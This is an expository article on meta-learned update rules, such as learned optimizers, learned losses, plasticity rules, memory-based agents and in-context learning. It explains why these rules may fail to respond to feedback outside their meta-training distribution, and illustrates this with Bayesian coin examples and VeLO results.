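# Do meta-learned update rules stay responsive to feedback outside their training distribution?

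## What is a meta-learned update rule, and what counts as responding to feedback?

A meta-learned update rule is a learning procedure that a computer found by training on many tasks. Most learning procedures in use are written by hand. Adam, for example, uses a fixed formula to turn a neural network's errors into small changes to its weights, the numbers that determine what the network does. Meta-learning trains the formula itself. *Improving Generalization in Meta Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Objectives* (Kirsch, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2019) traces the idea to work on genetic algorithms in 1987 and to an attempt in 1990 to learn an update rule for supervised learning.

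Meta-learned update rules are attractive because they make learning fast. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot cook that has trained in many kitchens and can therefore find its way around a new one after a few attempts, where training from scratch would be slow and possibly dangerous. The survey also notes that fitting a learning algorithm to its training tasks may make it less general elsewhere. Someone who later wants to teach the learner something those tasks didn't include depends on a rule that nobody wrote and that has no track record with that kind of lesson.

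### From a fixed step to a learned one

In ordinary gradient descent, a network with weights $w_t$ at step $t$ makes predictions on a batch of examples, and a loss function $\ell_t$ scores how wrong they are. The gradient $\nabla \ell_t(w_t)$ points in the direction in weight space that raises the loss fastest, so the optimizer steps the other way:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \alpha \, \nabla \ell_t(w_t)$$

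The learning rate $\alpha$ is a single number that sets the size of the step. Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *VeLO*, describe the move to a learned rule as a substitution. In place of $\alpha$ times the gradient stands a function $U$ with many adjustable numbers $\theta$ of its own:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - U(g_t, \ldots; \theta), \qquad g_t = \nabla \ell_t(w_t)$$

Here $U$ is a small neural network. The dots stand for its other inputs, such as the current weights, running averages of past gradients, the loss, and the fraction of training completed. The last of these lets the rule take large steps early in training and small ones later, a schedule an engineer would otherwise set by hand. Designers usually apply the same function to each weight separately, so one rule can be applied to networks of different sizes, though it may not train them all well.

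Finding good values for $\theta$ takes two nested loops. In the inner loop, one network learns one task by means of $U$. The outer loop, or meta-training, adjusts $\theta$ so that inner loops go better. Thérien, Joseph and colleagues (2026), in *µLO*, write down the standard objective, which in slightly simplified form is

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{tasks}} \left[ \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \ell(w_t) \right]$$

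The sum runs over the $T$ steps of one inner loop ($T$ is the unroll length), and the expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over tasks, each with its own data, loss function and starting weights. The parameters $\theta$ affect the sum only through the weights, because $U$ produces every $w_t$ after the first. A rule scores well if it reduces the loss quickly on average across tasks.

Backpropagation, the usual way to compute gradients, becomes unreliable over thousands of inner steps because a tiny change in $\theta$ can lead to a very different run. Researchers therefore often use evolution strategies, which add random noise to $\theta$, run an inner loop with each noisy copy, and shift $\theta$ towards the copies that performed best.

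The meta-training objective affects how the learned rule behaves. Metz and colleagues meta-trained VeLO to minimize the loss at the end of training rather than the average loss over the run, and it sometimes lets the loss stall or rise partway through. Someone who checked only the middle of such a run could wrongly conclude that the rule had failed.

The same two loops apply in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards instead of correct answers. Beck and colleagues treat the inner loop as a function that takes in everything the agent has experienced on a task and returns a policy (a way of choosing actions). The outer loop adjusts this function to raise the average reward its policies collect across tasks.

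### Five families of learned rules

Learned optimizers are the most direct case of a meta-learned update rule. After meta-training, the optimizer's parameters $\theta$ stay fixed while the weights of the network it trains change. The optimizer receives as feedback the gradient of a loss function written by a person, and sometimes the loss itself. *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) meta-trains one such optimizer, a small network, for 4.5 GPU hours on four image-classification tasks. The user sets the step size, so the learned rule does not determine the whole update.

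Kirsch and colleagues point out that a learned optimizer only modulates the gradient of a fixed objective, whereas their system, MetaGenRL, learns the objective, or loss, itself. At test time the learned loss stays fixed and its gradient trains a fresh agent's policy, while an ordinary hand-written rule trains a second network that estimates future reward. The inputs to the loss include the reward, the action taken and those estimates. The learned loss in *Evolved Policy Gradients* (2018) instead receives the agent's states and actions but no reward, except in environments where the reward cannot be worked out from what the agent observes. Kirsch and colleagues did not test MetaGenRL without the reward input because they expected the omission to be "disastrous" for learning under any other reward function.

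*Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, presents DiscoRL, the best-known recent rule for reinforcement learning. A population of agents learns under a shared meta-network. As Lehman (2025) explains in *AI that develops its own algorithms*, the outer loop uses the agents' collective experience to improve the meta-network and then repeats the process.

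Plasticity rules take their form from neuroscience. They change each connection using signals available at that connection, above all the activity of the two neurons it joins. Najarro and Risi (2020), in *Meta-Learning through Hebbian Plasticity in Random Networks*, used

$$\Delta w_{ij} = \eta \, (A \, o_i o_j + B \, o_i + C \, o_j + D)$$

where $o_i$ and $o_j$ are the activities of the sending and the receiving neuron. Evolution strategies set the coefficients $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$ and the rate $\eta$ separately for every connection, which came to 61,440 numbers for a simulated four-legged robot. These numbers then stay fixed. The robot starts each life with random weights, and the rule rewrites them at every time step. Reward guided the outer loop, but none reaches the robot during its life, when the rule has only the activity that the senses set off in the network.

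Other plasticity rules do use reward, so the word "plasticity" alone doesn't show whether a system can learn from it. *NeuroPlastic* (2026) describes three-factor rules, in which a third signal, carrying reward, novelty or relevance to the task, determines whether a connection changes and by how much. *Provably Sub-Linear Two-Timescale NeuroEvolution with Online Plasticity* (2026) uses such a rule, which multiplies sending activity, receiving activity and reward, but the rule is a standard one, and evolution shapes the network's wiring.

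A memory-based agent's weights don't change after meta-training. The standard design is RL², a recurrent network with an internal state. Beck and colleagues explain that at each step the network takes in the current situation, its previous action and the reward that followed, and updates this state. The state holds everything the agent learns about a task, persists across attempts at that task, and resets when a new task begins. The network needs the reward as an input because the agent isn't given the reward function in advance. Beck and colleagues contrast RL² with MAML, which meta-learns only the starting weights and then applies ordinary gradient steps. MAML's step is hand-written, and under certain conditions it can also learn tasks from outside the training distribution, a property theorists call consistency.

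Large language models are the fifth family. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), which introduced GPT-3, describes pretraining on text as the outer loop of a meta-learning process and calls the inner loop in-context learning. The weights stay fixed during the inner loop, and feedback such as worked examples, instructions or a user's complaint enters through the context, which is the text so far. Because the pretraining tasks are implicit in the training text, nobody can list exactly what the meta-training distribution contains. The paper also leaves open whether the model learns a new task from its examples or recognizes one from its training.

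More recent work builds the outer loop deliberately. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Klissarov, Cook and colleagues, 2026) pairs a student model with a teacher that has access to the solution and gives hints after each wrong answer. Reinforcement learning adjusts the student's weights, with a reward only if the student reaches the right answer within a set number of turns. The training therefore targets the use of feedback within a conversation. *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (2026) takes the same approach with a fixed teacher.

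### Five ways to leave the meta-training distribution

The term "out of distribution" is vague unless we specify what differs from meta-training. For example, a rule may have been meta-trained on a thousand kinds of task but only one length of training. Five kinds of shift come up repeatedly in the literature.

- The task can be new. Moudgil and colleagues meta-trained their optimizer on images of 8 by 8 pixels and then used it to train language models.
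- The model can be larger. Thérien and colleagues note that merely widening a network's layers, or adding more of them, can be a meaningful shift for a learned optimizer. The largest language model in the tests of Moudgil and colleagues was about a million times the size of the networks in meta-training.
- Training can run longer. Thérien and colleagues meta-trained on runs of 1,000 steps and count every later step as out of distribution.
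- The reward function can be new while the world stays the same. Beck and colleagues illustrate meta-training with an agent that learns to find goals placed on a circle around its starting point. Another goal on the circle means another reward function, but one within the distribution. A goal far outside the circle, or a reward for keeping away from the goal, is not.
- The kind of signal can be new. An agent used to numerical rewards might receive a written correction, or an optimizer used to the gradients of image classification might receive the much noisier gradients of reinforcement learning.

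A new kind of signal can make a rule fail more completely than the other shifts can, because the rule may have no input for it. For example, the rule in Najarro and Risi's robot has no input for reward, so reward cannot change how the robot learns during its life. In other cases the input exists but carried nothing useful during meta-training, and only an experiment can show how it affects the rule's updates.

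Real tests often combine several shifts. A large language model differs from a small image classifier in task, size and length of training, so we can't tell which difference caused a failure there. Partly for this reason, Thérien and colleagues vary width, depth and length separately. They call success on unfamiliar tasks meta-generalization and define it as performing well, which is a broader requirement than responding to feedback.

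### What responding means

A learner is responsive if it meets three conditions when the feedback changes. Its behavior must change, the change must be in the direction the feedback indicates, and the change must be as large as needed.

The question of change has a formal counterpart. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, measure how far an agent's observations $O$ influence its actions $A$. (They call this quantity plasticity, in a sense wider than the synaptic one.) For a given environment it is the directed information

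$$\mathbb{I}(O_{1:n} \to A_{1:n}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{I}(O_{1:i}; A_i \mid A_{1:i-1})$$

Each term measures how much the observations so far reduce uncertainty about the next action, given the earlier actions. An agent scores zero if it always takes the same action or if its actions depend only on its own past actions.

The measure has two limitations as a test of responsiveness to feedback. It counts every observation, not just feedback, so an agent that responds to its camera but ignores its reward still scores above zero. It also can't be negative, so an agent that reliably did the opposite of each correction could score as high as an obedient one. Abel and colleagues also prove that every agent scores zero in a fully deterministic environment, because its observations could not have been different. A practical test should therefore vary the feedback, hold the rest of the situation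 fixed, and compare what the learner does.

It is easy to judge whether a model changed in the direction the feedback called for when the feedback is a gradient, but harder when it is a sentence. Klissarov and colleagues show two commercial models that were each asked to "be concise" just after giving a long explanation. One rewrote the explanation in shorter form. The other said it would keep its answers short from then on but left the explanation unchanged. Both responded to the request, but only the first did what the user evidently wanted.

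Performance is most closely related to whether a learner gets all the way, but it cannot answer all three questions. A small invented example shows why. A learner has a single weight $w$, which starts at 0, and its feedback is the gradient of a loss that is smallest when $w$ equals a target. In every meta-training task, the target was +1 and the loss was $\frac{1}{2}(w-1)^2$. On the new problem, the loss is five times as steep and the target may be +1 or −1. Three update rules each run for three steps.

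| Rule | $w$ after three steps, target +1 | $w$ after three steps, target −1 | Loss, target −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract half the gradient | 4.375 | −4.375 | 28.5 |
| Go to +1 and stay there | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Move 0.1 against the gradient | 0.3 | −0.3 | 1.2 |

The rule that subtracts half the gradient diverges, because each step moves toward the target but overshoots it by more than the last, and the loss climbs from 2.5 to 28.5. It is still clearly responding to feedback, since flipping the target flips its whole path. Its steps are too large, and on this problem a step two-fifths the size would reach the target immediately. The rule that goes to +1 has zero loss when the target is +1, and a much lower loss than the diverging rule when the target is −1, but it does the same thing in both cases and more feedback would not change that. The rule with small steps moves in the right direction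 but hasn't reached the target. With more steps it would get close, unless it had also learned to stop after three, as a rule trained only on short runs might.

Real systems show the same difference. A learned optimizer that becomes unstable on a very wide network resembles the diverging rule. Klissarov and colleagues report that a model gave the same wrong answer after each of two precise corrections to its mathematics, which they describe as a possible "lack of in-context plasticity". Both would count as failures on a benchmark, but the optimizer may need only a smaller step, while the model didn't use the corrections at all.

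The standard meta-training objective does not separate these cases either. The target in the original tasks was always +1. The rule that subtracts half the gradient closes half the remaining distance to the target at each step, while the rule that goes straight to +1 reaches it in one step, so the outer loop would pick the second rule even though it ignores feedback.

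## Why might a learned learner ignore feedback it was not trained on?

Real meta-training is far more varied than the single-weight example, but the resulting rule can still fail to use new feedback for any of four reasons. The rule may have no input for the signal. The true task may lie outside the set of tasks the rule can infer. The signal may be much larger or smaller than any in meta-training. Or the learner's actions may prevent it from receiving the feedback that would correct it. These failures can produce similar behavior, but they need different fixes.

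### The rule has no input for the signal

Sending more of a signal doesn't help if the learned rule has no input for it. The rule in Najarro and Risi's robot has no input for reward, and the learned loss in *Evolved Policy Gradients* has the same limitation when it receives no reward.

The feedback a learned rule receives can also leave out information the rule needs. Finn and Levine (2017), in *Meta-Learning and Universality*, point out that the gradients of some common loss functions don't reveal the correct answer. Suppose a model predicts 0 and the right answer is either 2 or 200. The gradient of the squared error is −4 in the first case and −400 in the second, so it shows the size of the error. The gradient of the absolute error is −1 in both. A hand-written optimizer can handle this by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient after each. A rule that must adapt in one step,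 from the gradient alone, cannot tell the two cases apart.

A third case is an input that was unused during meta-training. Suppose designers reserve an input for human approval but keep it at zero until meta-training ends. Backpropagation changes a weight in proportion to the input it multiplies, so the training loss never changes the weights on this input. They keep their random starting values, or shrink toward zero if training penalizes large weights. When someone later sends approval through this input, the agent reacts in an arbitrary direction or hardly at all.

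A learner must also retain feedback long enough to use it. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) gave some agents a window of recent observations instead of a recurrent memory. Short windows badly hurt performance, though the length an agent needed depended on the task.

### The true task lies outside the set it can infer

This mechanism is subtler, because the learner receives the feedback, processes it correctly according to its learned update rule and still ends up wrong. It follows from a result about memory-based agents in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang et al., 2019).

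Take an agent whose job is to predict a sequence. Each round of meta-training draws a task $\theta$ with probability $P(\theta)$ and then draws a sequence $x$ from that task. The training loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the sequence. Nothing tells the network which task it faces. Averaged over tasks, the loss of a predictor $\pi$ is

$$-\sum_\theta P(\theta) \sum_x P(x \mid \theta) \log \pi(x) \;=\; -\sum_x P(x) \log \pi(x), \qquad P(x) = \sum_\theta P(\theta)\,P(x \mid \theta)$$

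The right-hand side is smallest when $\pi$ equals $P$, the mixture of all the training tasks. The best possible network therefore makes its next prediction by the formula

$$\pi(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_\theta P(\theta \mid x_{<t})\, P(x_t \mid \theta, x_{<t})$$

The output is an average of the predictions for each known task, weighted by how probable that task is given the observations so far. This is Bayesian inference with the meta-training distribution as the prior. The network learns to approximate it because no other way of predicting achieves a lower average loss. A task with prior probability zero starts with no weight, and no amount of evidence can give it any, because Bayes' rule only multiplies existing weights.

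Suppose, for example, that we meta-train a learner on coins that land heads with probability 0.6 or 0.9, each equally likely, and then test it on a coin with probability 0.1. Before the first toss, it predicts heads with probability 0.75. Each tail multiplies the odds in favor of the 0.6 coin by 4 (0.4/0.1), and each head multiplies them by 2/3 (0.6/0.9), so after 1 head and 9 tails the odds are about 175,000 to 1. The prediction has fallen to 0.60 and can't go lower, because it is always a weighted average of 0.6 and 0.9. A simple frequency counter that starts with one imaginary head and one imaginary tail predicts 2/12, or 0.17. After 1,000 tosses in the same proportion, the counter predicts 0.10 and the learner still predicts 0.60.

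The learner's prediction moved in the right direction but stopped 0.5 away from the true probability. Its long-run log loss is 1.26 bits per toss, compared with 1 bit for a fixed guess of 50–50 and 0.47 for the true probability, so on this coin it would do better to ignore what it learned in meta-training. Its prediction eventually approaches 0.6 for every coin with a heads probability below about 0.77 and 0.9 for every coin above that, so it does not distinguish between unfamiliar coins within either group.

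Ortega and colleagues also bound the ideal learner's total excess loss on any task $\theta^*$ that the prior includes. Over any number of observations, this loss is at most $\log\left(1/P(\theta^*)\right)$. For either of the two familiar coins, the bound is one bit. For the 0.1 coin, which the prior excludes, it is infinite, and the actual excess grows by 0.79 bits with every toss. If meta-training had included this coin just once in a million draws, the bound would be 20 bits, and the ideal learner would adapt after about two dozen tosses. So it can still learn a task that was very rare in meta-training, though more slowly, but may be unable to learn one that was absent.

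The theory describes a perfect minimizer of the training loss. To test whether real networks behave as it predicts, Mikulik and colleagues trained recurrent networks on ten prediction tasks and four bandit tasks, in which an agent chooses repeatedly between two levers with unknown payouts. They picked tasks simple enough for them to compute the Bayes-optimal behavior exactly. Across ten training runs per task, the networks' predictions and earnings were "virtually indistinguishable" from the optimum. The networks also resembled the Bayes-optimal agent internally. When Mikulik and colleagues fitted a map from a network's internal states to the optimal agent's, the agent's outputs at the mapped states closely reproduced the network's. The reverse simulation was less accurate, probably because the network's memory keeps distinctions that don't matter, such as the order in which heads and tails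 arrived. They warn that in harder domains the network may be unable to represent the optimal behavior, or training may not reach it.

A real network could therefore depart from the coin example. In this meta-training distribution, about one sequence in 1,270 has one head in ten tosses, so training would shape the network's prediction in that case. Ten heads in a hundred tosses would practically never occur. Ortega and colleagues note that a network's response to combinations of input and memory that it never encountered in training depends on how it happens to generalize. After those hundred tosses, the prediction might fall below 0.60, but nothing in meta-training would have pushed it toward 0.10.

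The prior also determines how quickly a learner gives up a conclusion. If someone swapped in the familiar 0.9 coin after those 1,000 tosses, the ideal learner would need more than 5,000 further tosses to return to even odds, because coins never changed partway through in meta-training. This slowness isn't inherent in learning through memory. Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, trained networks on sources that switch without notice, and the networks behaved as if they were inferring when the switches happened.

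A later experiment tested whether better-chosen input can overcome the limits of the prior. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) pretrained small networks on coins of every possible bias. They then searched for a prefix, a short stretch of input placed before the tosses, that would make the network predict optimally for a chosen target. When the target was a single coin with probability 0.2, the best search method found such a prefix. When the target was an even mixture of coins with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8, none of the four methods found one, even when the prefix was lengthened from 6 to 25 elements, but retraining all the weights worked.

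The failure has a Bayesian explanation. After pretraining on coins of every bias, the ideal learner's beliefs about a coin's bias have a single peak, whatever tosses it sees. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues extend the argument to tasks that require behavior unlike any in pretraining, which an ideal predictor may be able to learn only if its weights change. If pretraining drew biases from the whole range, a coin whose exact bias never came up would not be such a task. The researchers add that it may be hard to tell what is new to today's largest models.

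### The signal has an unfamiliar magnitude

Meta-training shapes how a neural-network update rule responds to inputs within a certain range. Outside that range, the response depends on the network's architecture. Many networks pass numbers through a squashing function such as tanh, which turns any input into a value between −1 and 1. If rewards in meta-training ran from 0 to 1, tanh turned them into values from 0 to 0.76, so small and large rewards stayed well apart. But rewards of 50 and 60 both become 1.00, identical to dozens of decimal places. An agent choosing between two actions with those payoffs then gets no usable information about which is better, although it would still register a change from reward to punishment.

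Other networks use functions that keep rising in a straight line. In these networks, a gradient a thousand times larger than any in meta-training can produce a step about a thousand times larger, and the learner overshoots like the diverging rule in the single-weight example. Clipping the step prevents this, but steps at the limit no longer grow with the gradient. Very weak feedback gets lost because a network adds constants to its inputs, and these dominate the result if the feedback is ten thousand times smaller than usual.

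This is usually the easiest of the four failures to diagnose and repair. If dividing all rewards by 50 restores learning, their size was the problem. Adam makes a similar correction by dividing each gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. Rescaling cannot help the coin learner, because its observations were ordinary heads and tails throughout.

Running a network for longer than it ran in training can have a similar effect, because its memory can enter states that it never reached in training. Moderately longer runs seem to do little harm. Mikulik and colleagues trained networks on 20 steps and found that their behavior carried over to 30. The tuned networks of Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues mostly lost little accuracy on the single coin at four times their tuning length.

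### The learner's exploration never produces the informative feedback

A learner's actions can determine what feedback it receives. Suppose that in every meta-training task the left lever paid out 70 percent of the time and the right lever either 20 or 50 percent. The optimal agent never pulls the right lever, because the left one is always better. In a new task, the right lever pays out every time. The agent keeps pulling left, wins about 70 percent of the time, and receives no feedback that conflicts with what it learned. It would therefore fail to adapt even if it had an input for reward, a memory and a suitable response to surprise.

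Ordinary gradient updates don't remove this problem. A basic policy-gradient method estimates its update by averaging

$$R \; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a)$$

over the actions $a$ that the agent tried, where $R$ is the return that followed and $\pi_\theta(a)$ is the probability of choosing that action. If every return is zero, so is the update. Xiong, Zintgraf and colleagues (2021), in *On the Practical Consistency of Meta-Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, observed this in a navigation agent that searched only where goals had been in meta-training.

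Researchers can test whether exploration is at fault by showing the agent a record in which someone pulls the right lever and gets the reward, instead of letting the agent choose. If the agent then changes its behavior, its update rule was sound and only its exploration failed. Otherwise, another mechanism must be involved.

### What consistency guarantees

The property that the coin learner lacks is consistency. Xiong and colleagues quote a definition by Chelsea Finn, who treats a learning algorithm as a function $f$ that takes a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ from a task $\mathcal{T}$ and a new input $x^*$ and returns a prediction. The algorithm is consistent if

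$$\lim_{|\mathcal{D}| \to \infty} f(\mathcal{D}, x^*) \to y^* \qquad \forall\, x^*, y^* \in \mathcal{T}$$

where $y^*$ is the correct output. With unlimited data, in other words, the learner ends up with the right answer to every question the task can pose, whatever it learned before.

The frequency counter satisfies this for every coin, and the two-coin learner only for its own two. Yet the counter is also a Bayesian learner, optimal for a prior that treats all biases as equally likely. Ortega and colleagues show that a small network meta-trained on coins develops a memory very similar to the counter's. The same kind of network, trained the same way, could thus become either learner, depending on which coins the designers use in meta-training. The counter is consistent only for independent tosses. If heads and tails strictly alternate, it will keep predicting about 50–50, although the next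 toss is certain.

Researchers usually call MAML and its relatives consistent because they adapt by gradient descent. That label depends on having unlimited data, which is never available. It also depends on gradient descent finding the right function for a deep network. There is no general proof that it does, and Xiong and colleagues say the usual justification is that it works in practice. In reinforcement learning, policy gradients must succeed from any starting weights, but Xiong and colleagues point out that deep reinforcement learning typically has no such guarantee. The missing guarantee matters here because meta-training chooses the starting weights for other tasks. The data must also contain the answer, as the lever example shows.

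RL² is not called consistent because, even with more data on an unfamiliar task, nothing guarantees that its internal state can represent the task, or that its fixed weights would use that state well if it could. Xiong and colleagues suspect that inconsistency may be harder to overcome in systems that learn something other than a policy, such as a loss function.

### What the universality theorem proves

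The theorem of Finn and Levine can seem to promise more than consistency does. It concerns MAML. After one gradient step from the learned starting weights $\theta$ on a dataset $\mathcal{D}$, MAML's prediction for a new input is

$$\hat{y}^* = f\big(x^*;\; \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\mathcal{D}, \theta)\big)$$

Finn and Levine prove that, for a deep enough network, some choice of starting weights makes this expression approximate any continuous function of the dataset and the new input that doesn't depend on the order of the examples. The proof requires that the inputs and outputs be bounded, that the learning rate not be zero, and that the correct label be recoverable from the gradient of the loss. Squared error and cross-entropy meet the last condition, but absolute error does not, for the reason given earlier. If the labels are numerical, the proof also requires that no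 two examples share an input.

The proof constructs such a network. A single gradient step can change each layer's weight matrix only in a very restricted way, but a stack of many layers can combine these restricted changes into a complex one. Information about the inputs travels forward, and information about the labels travels backward with the error. The gradient step stores both in the weights, and the final layers read them out and compute whatever function the designer wants.

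The theorem shows that learning only the starting point sacrifices no expressive power compared with learning the whole update rule. But it guarantees only that suitable weights exist, and meta-training may not find them. It also covers bad learning algorithms as well as good ones. "Any function of the dataset" includes the function that the two-coin learner computes, so some starting weights would make a MAML learner just as unresponsive to feedback after its one step. Finn and Levine note that their construction works even if the gradient points in the wrong direction. In that construction, the gradient carries information that the rest of the network can use in any way. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect MAML to adapt well to unfamiliar tasks.

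In the same paper, Finn and Levine meta-trained learners to fit sine waves with amplitudes between 0.1 and 5, then tested them on amplitudes from 5 to 10 and on unfamiliar phases. They also trained learners to recognize handwritten characters from one example each and tested them on stretched or slanted digits. MAML did about as well as two learned alternatives, SNAIL and MetaNet, on familiar tasks, and outperformed them as the tasks became less familiar. Extra gradient steps improved MAML further, especially on the unfamiliar sine waves. These are small problems, but the results fit the idea that a hand-written update step keeps improving the fit to the data after the learned starting point has stopped being useful.

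### Can meta-training produce a general procedure?

In the Bayesian account, the prior can be broad. A designer can meta-train on every kind of coin to prepare for unfamiliar ones, or prepare for unfamiliar tasks in general by building in a step that doesn't depend on the task, such as MAML's. The theoretical extreme is a predictor whose prior covers every computable sequence. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues show that a suitable prompt could bring it arbitrarily close to any computable target, but the prompt might have to be very long. Whether short prompts would suffice is an open problem.

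Some evidence also suggests that networks can learn more than the ideal account predicts. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós and colleagues (2023) trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to solve regression problems from examples in the context. They varied the number of different problems while holding the total number of training sequences fixed. With up to about 64 problems, the network closely matched the Bayesian estimator restricted to those problems and couldn't solve new ones. Above a threshold number of problems, it departed from this estimator and solved new ones. The new problems were still regressions, so the procedure was general only within that family.

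The more general network was worse by the standard of the training objective, because the optimal estimator for the training problems is one whose prior covers only those problems. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) disputes that the network's learning was "non-Bayesian" and attributes the departure from the Bayesian ideal to pretraining, which failed to settle on the solution that the data favored. On either account, the network was more general only because it missed the optimum. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues expect models to approach the Bayesian ideal as they improve. If they are right, a stronger model trained on a fixed list of tasks might stick more closely to those tasks.

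Not every kind of breadth helps, either. Liu (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, derives upper limits on how far performance can fall between training and test environments. One term measures the mismatch between the two environments, which can come from the starting situations, the effects of actions or the rewards. Collecting more training tasks doesn't shrink this term. If rewards involve no chance, the term becomes infinite when even one situation gives a reward of 1 in training and 0 in the test. An infinite limit means that this theory can't rule out failure, but it doesn't show that an agent will fail. Another of Liu's results, for agents tested on a subset of their training tasks, suggests that adding tasks only weakly related to the target has limited benefit.

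On tasks like those in meta-training, a general procedure and a wide lookup over known tasks can give the same answers, so a test has to use tasks that are progressively less like the training ones. For coins, one would present biases from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1 and plot the learner's final prediction against the true bias. A general procedure gives a straight line, while the two-coin learner's prediction jumps once, at a true bias near 0.77. A longer run would also help tell them apart, because a general procedure's error keeps falling with more data and a lookup's levels off. Where the training tasks can be listed, Raventós and colleagues provide a sharper test, which compares the network with an explicit lookup over the same list on both old and new tasks.

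Finding a record of feedback in a network's internal states is not conclusive evidence that its predictions respond to that feedback. On the bandit tasks, Mikulik and colleagues could closely map the internal states of even untrained networks onto those of the optimal agent, probably because a large random network gives almost every history its own state. A network's memory can therefore contain a full record of the tosses even if its predictions never fall below 0.6.

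## How do learned optimizers behave on unfamiliar training problems?

The learner meta-trained on two coins could never reach an unfamiliar answer, because its weights were fixed and it could only mix the answers it already had. A learned optimizer, by contrast, changes the weights of the network in training, and at every step it receives the gradient of whatever loss the user has chosen. If the user switches to a different loss, the gradient changes too, so the optimizer receives information about the new objective through an input it already has. If it fails on an unfamiliar problem, it should therefore be because its steps are the wrong size, which makes training diverge or stall, and not because it ignores the objective. Most of the evidence fits this, but researchers have mainly measured how low the loss went and have seldom checked how an optimizer reacts when the feedback changes.

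### Why a learned optimizer uses the gradient at all

In the single-weight example, the rule that moves the weight to +1 received a gradient but did not use it, which worked because every meta-training task had the same answer. Learned optimizers are meta-trained on more varied tasks. The same small function updates every weight, each inner loop starts from random weights, and the best value of any one weight depends on those starting weights and on the data. Moving the weights to fixed values would not lower the loss on all such tasks, so a rule has to use the gradient to score well in meta-training.

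It can still use the gradient badly. A small enough update lowers the loss if

$$\nabla \ell_t(w_t) \cdot U(g_t, \ldots; \theta) > 0$$

which means that the step points at least partly downhill. Ordinary gradient descent always satisfies this condition, because its update is the gradient times a positive number. A neural network $U$ has other inputs as well, and nothing in its design enforces the condition for gradients unlike those of meta-training.

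In *Reverse Engineering Learned Optimizers Reveals Known and Novel Mechanisms* (2020), Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues meta-trained small recurrent optimizers on simple problems, examined how they worked, and found techniques that engineers already write by hand. These included momentum, which averages recent gradients to smooth out noise; clipping, which caps the response to very large gradients; and schedules that change the step size during a run. Momentum and clipping both act on the gradient, which supports the idea that these rules respond to it. But meta-training also sets details such as how large a gradient must be before clipping begins, and these stay fixed on a new problem even if they don't suit it.

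Metz and colleagues saw schedules in VeLO, too, with steps that often grew at the start of a run and shrank toward the end, though nobody had programmed this. Step sizes differed by up to six orders of magnitude between the weight matrices of a single network, far more than under any hand-written optimizer they examined. VeLO therefore adjusts a great deal to each problem, and a poor adjustment can do a lot of harm.

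### Success on one task, divergence on the next

Early learned optimizers did well on the tasks they were meta-trained on. In *Practical Tradeoffs Between Memory, Compute, and Performance in Learned Optimizers*, Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2022) built one with only 197 parameters. For each weight, it takes in 39 quantities, such as the gradient and its averages over several time spans. They meta-trained optimizers on one task at a time, with runs of 2,000 steps, and tested them mainly on the same task. In those tests, learned optimizers could reach a lower average loss than tuned hand-written ones, though each step took more computation.

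In *A Closer Look at Learned Optimization*, Harrison, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein (2022) meta-trained the 197-parameter optimizer to train a small classifier of clothing pictures, then tested it on four unfamiliar networks, two for images and two for language. Training diverged on all four. It also diverged on familiar tasks when the run continued past the 2,000 steps used in meta-training. Researchers call this meta-overfitting because the update rule fits its meta-training tasks at the expense of others, much as an ordinary network can fit its training examples too closely.

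### VeLO: thousands of tasks

One response to meta-overfitting is to meta-train on far more tasks. For VeLO, Metz and colleagues wrote a program that generates tasks by drawing a type of network, a dataset, a loss function and a size. Meta-training took about 4,000 TPU-months, equivalent to running one of Google's AI chips for more than 300 years. VeLO trained faster than Adam with a tuned learning rate on all 83 test tasks, which resembled the meta-training ones. It was more than four times as fast on about half of them and more than 16 times as fast on 14 percent.

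VeLO also worked on some kinds of network that were not included in its meta-training. Without any tuning, it matched or beat the usual optimizers on networks that reconstruct a three-dimensional scene from photographs, on object detection, and on a 200-million-parameter model that learned 46 Atari games from recorded play. VeLO therefore coped well with new architectures and datasets, but its performance declined when other things changed.

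The learned optimizer VeLO fell behind tuned hand-written optimizers on models above about 500 million parameters, and few of its meta-training tasks had been even a twentieth that size. Many runs on a language model of 100 million parameters diverged because the signals inside the network kept growing. Metz and colleagues stopped this by adding weight decay, a hand-written term that pulls every weight slightly toward zero. An 8-billion-parameter model remained unstable even with weight decay.

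VeLO also had trouble with long training runs. Its meta-training covered runs of up to 200,000 steps. On a network that predicts the energies of crystals, VeLO got better results in 46,000 steps than the optimizer then in use got in 184,000. But in runs of 200,000 steps or more, VeLO's results were worse than in shorter runs.

VeLO can have trouble training a network that has already been trained. This is the most relevant failure for anyone who wants to correct an existing model, because that usually means training it further, on new examples or a new objective. During meta-training, every run began from random weights, and users must tell VeLO in advance how many steps a run will have. Metz and colleagues compared four ways of extending a finished run, on 620 tasks. The best method, which came first in 49 percent of cases, was to keep the optimizer's internal state and declare a larger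 total number of steps. Continuing past the declared end came last in 52 percent of cases, and the loss tended to drift slowly upward. Resetting the internal state often made the loss jump and then only partly recover. The loss also jumped immediately when VeLO took over a network that another optimizer had partly trained.

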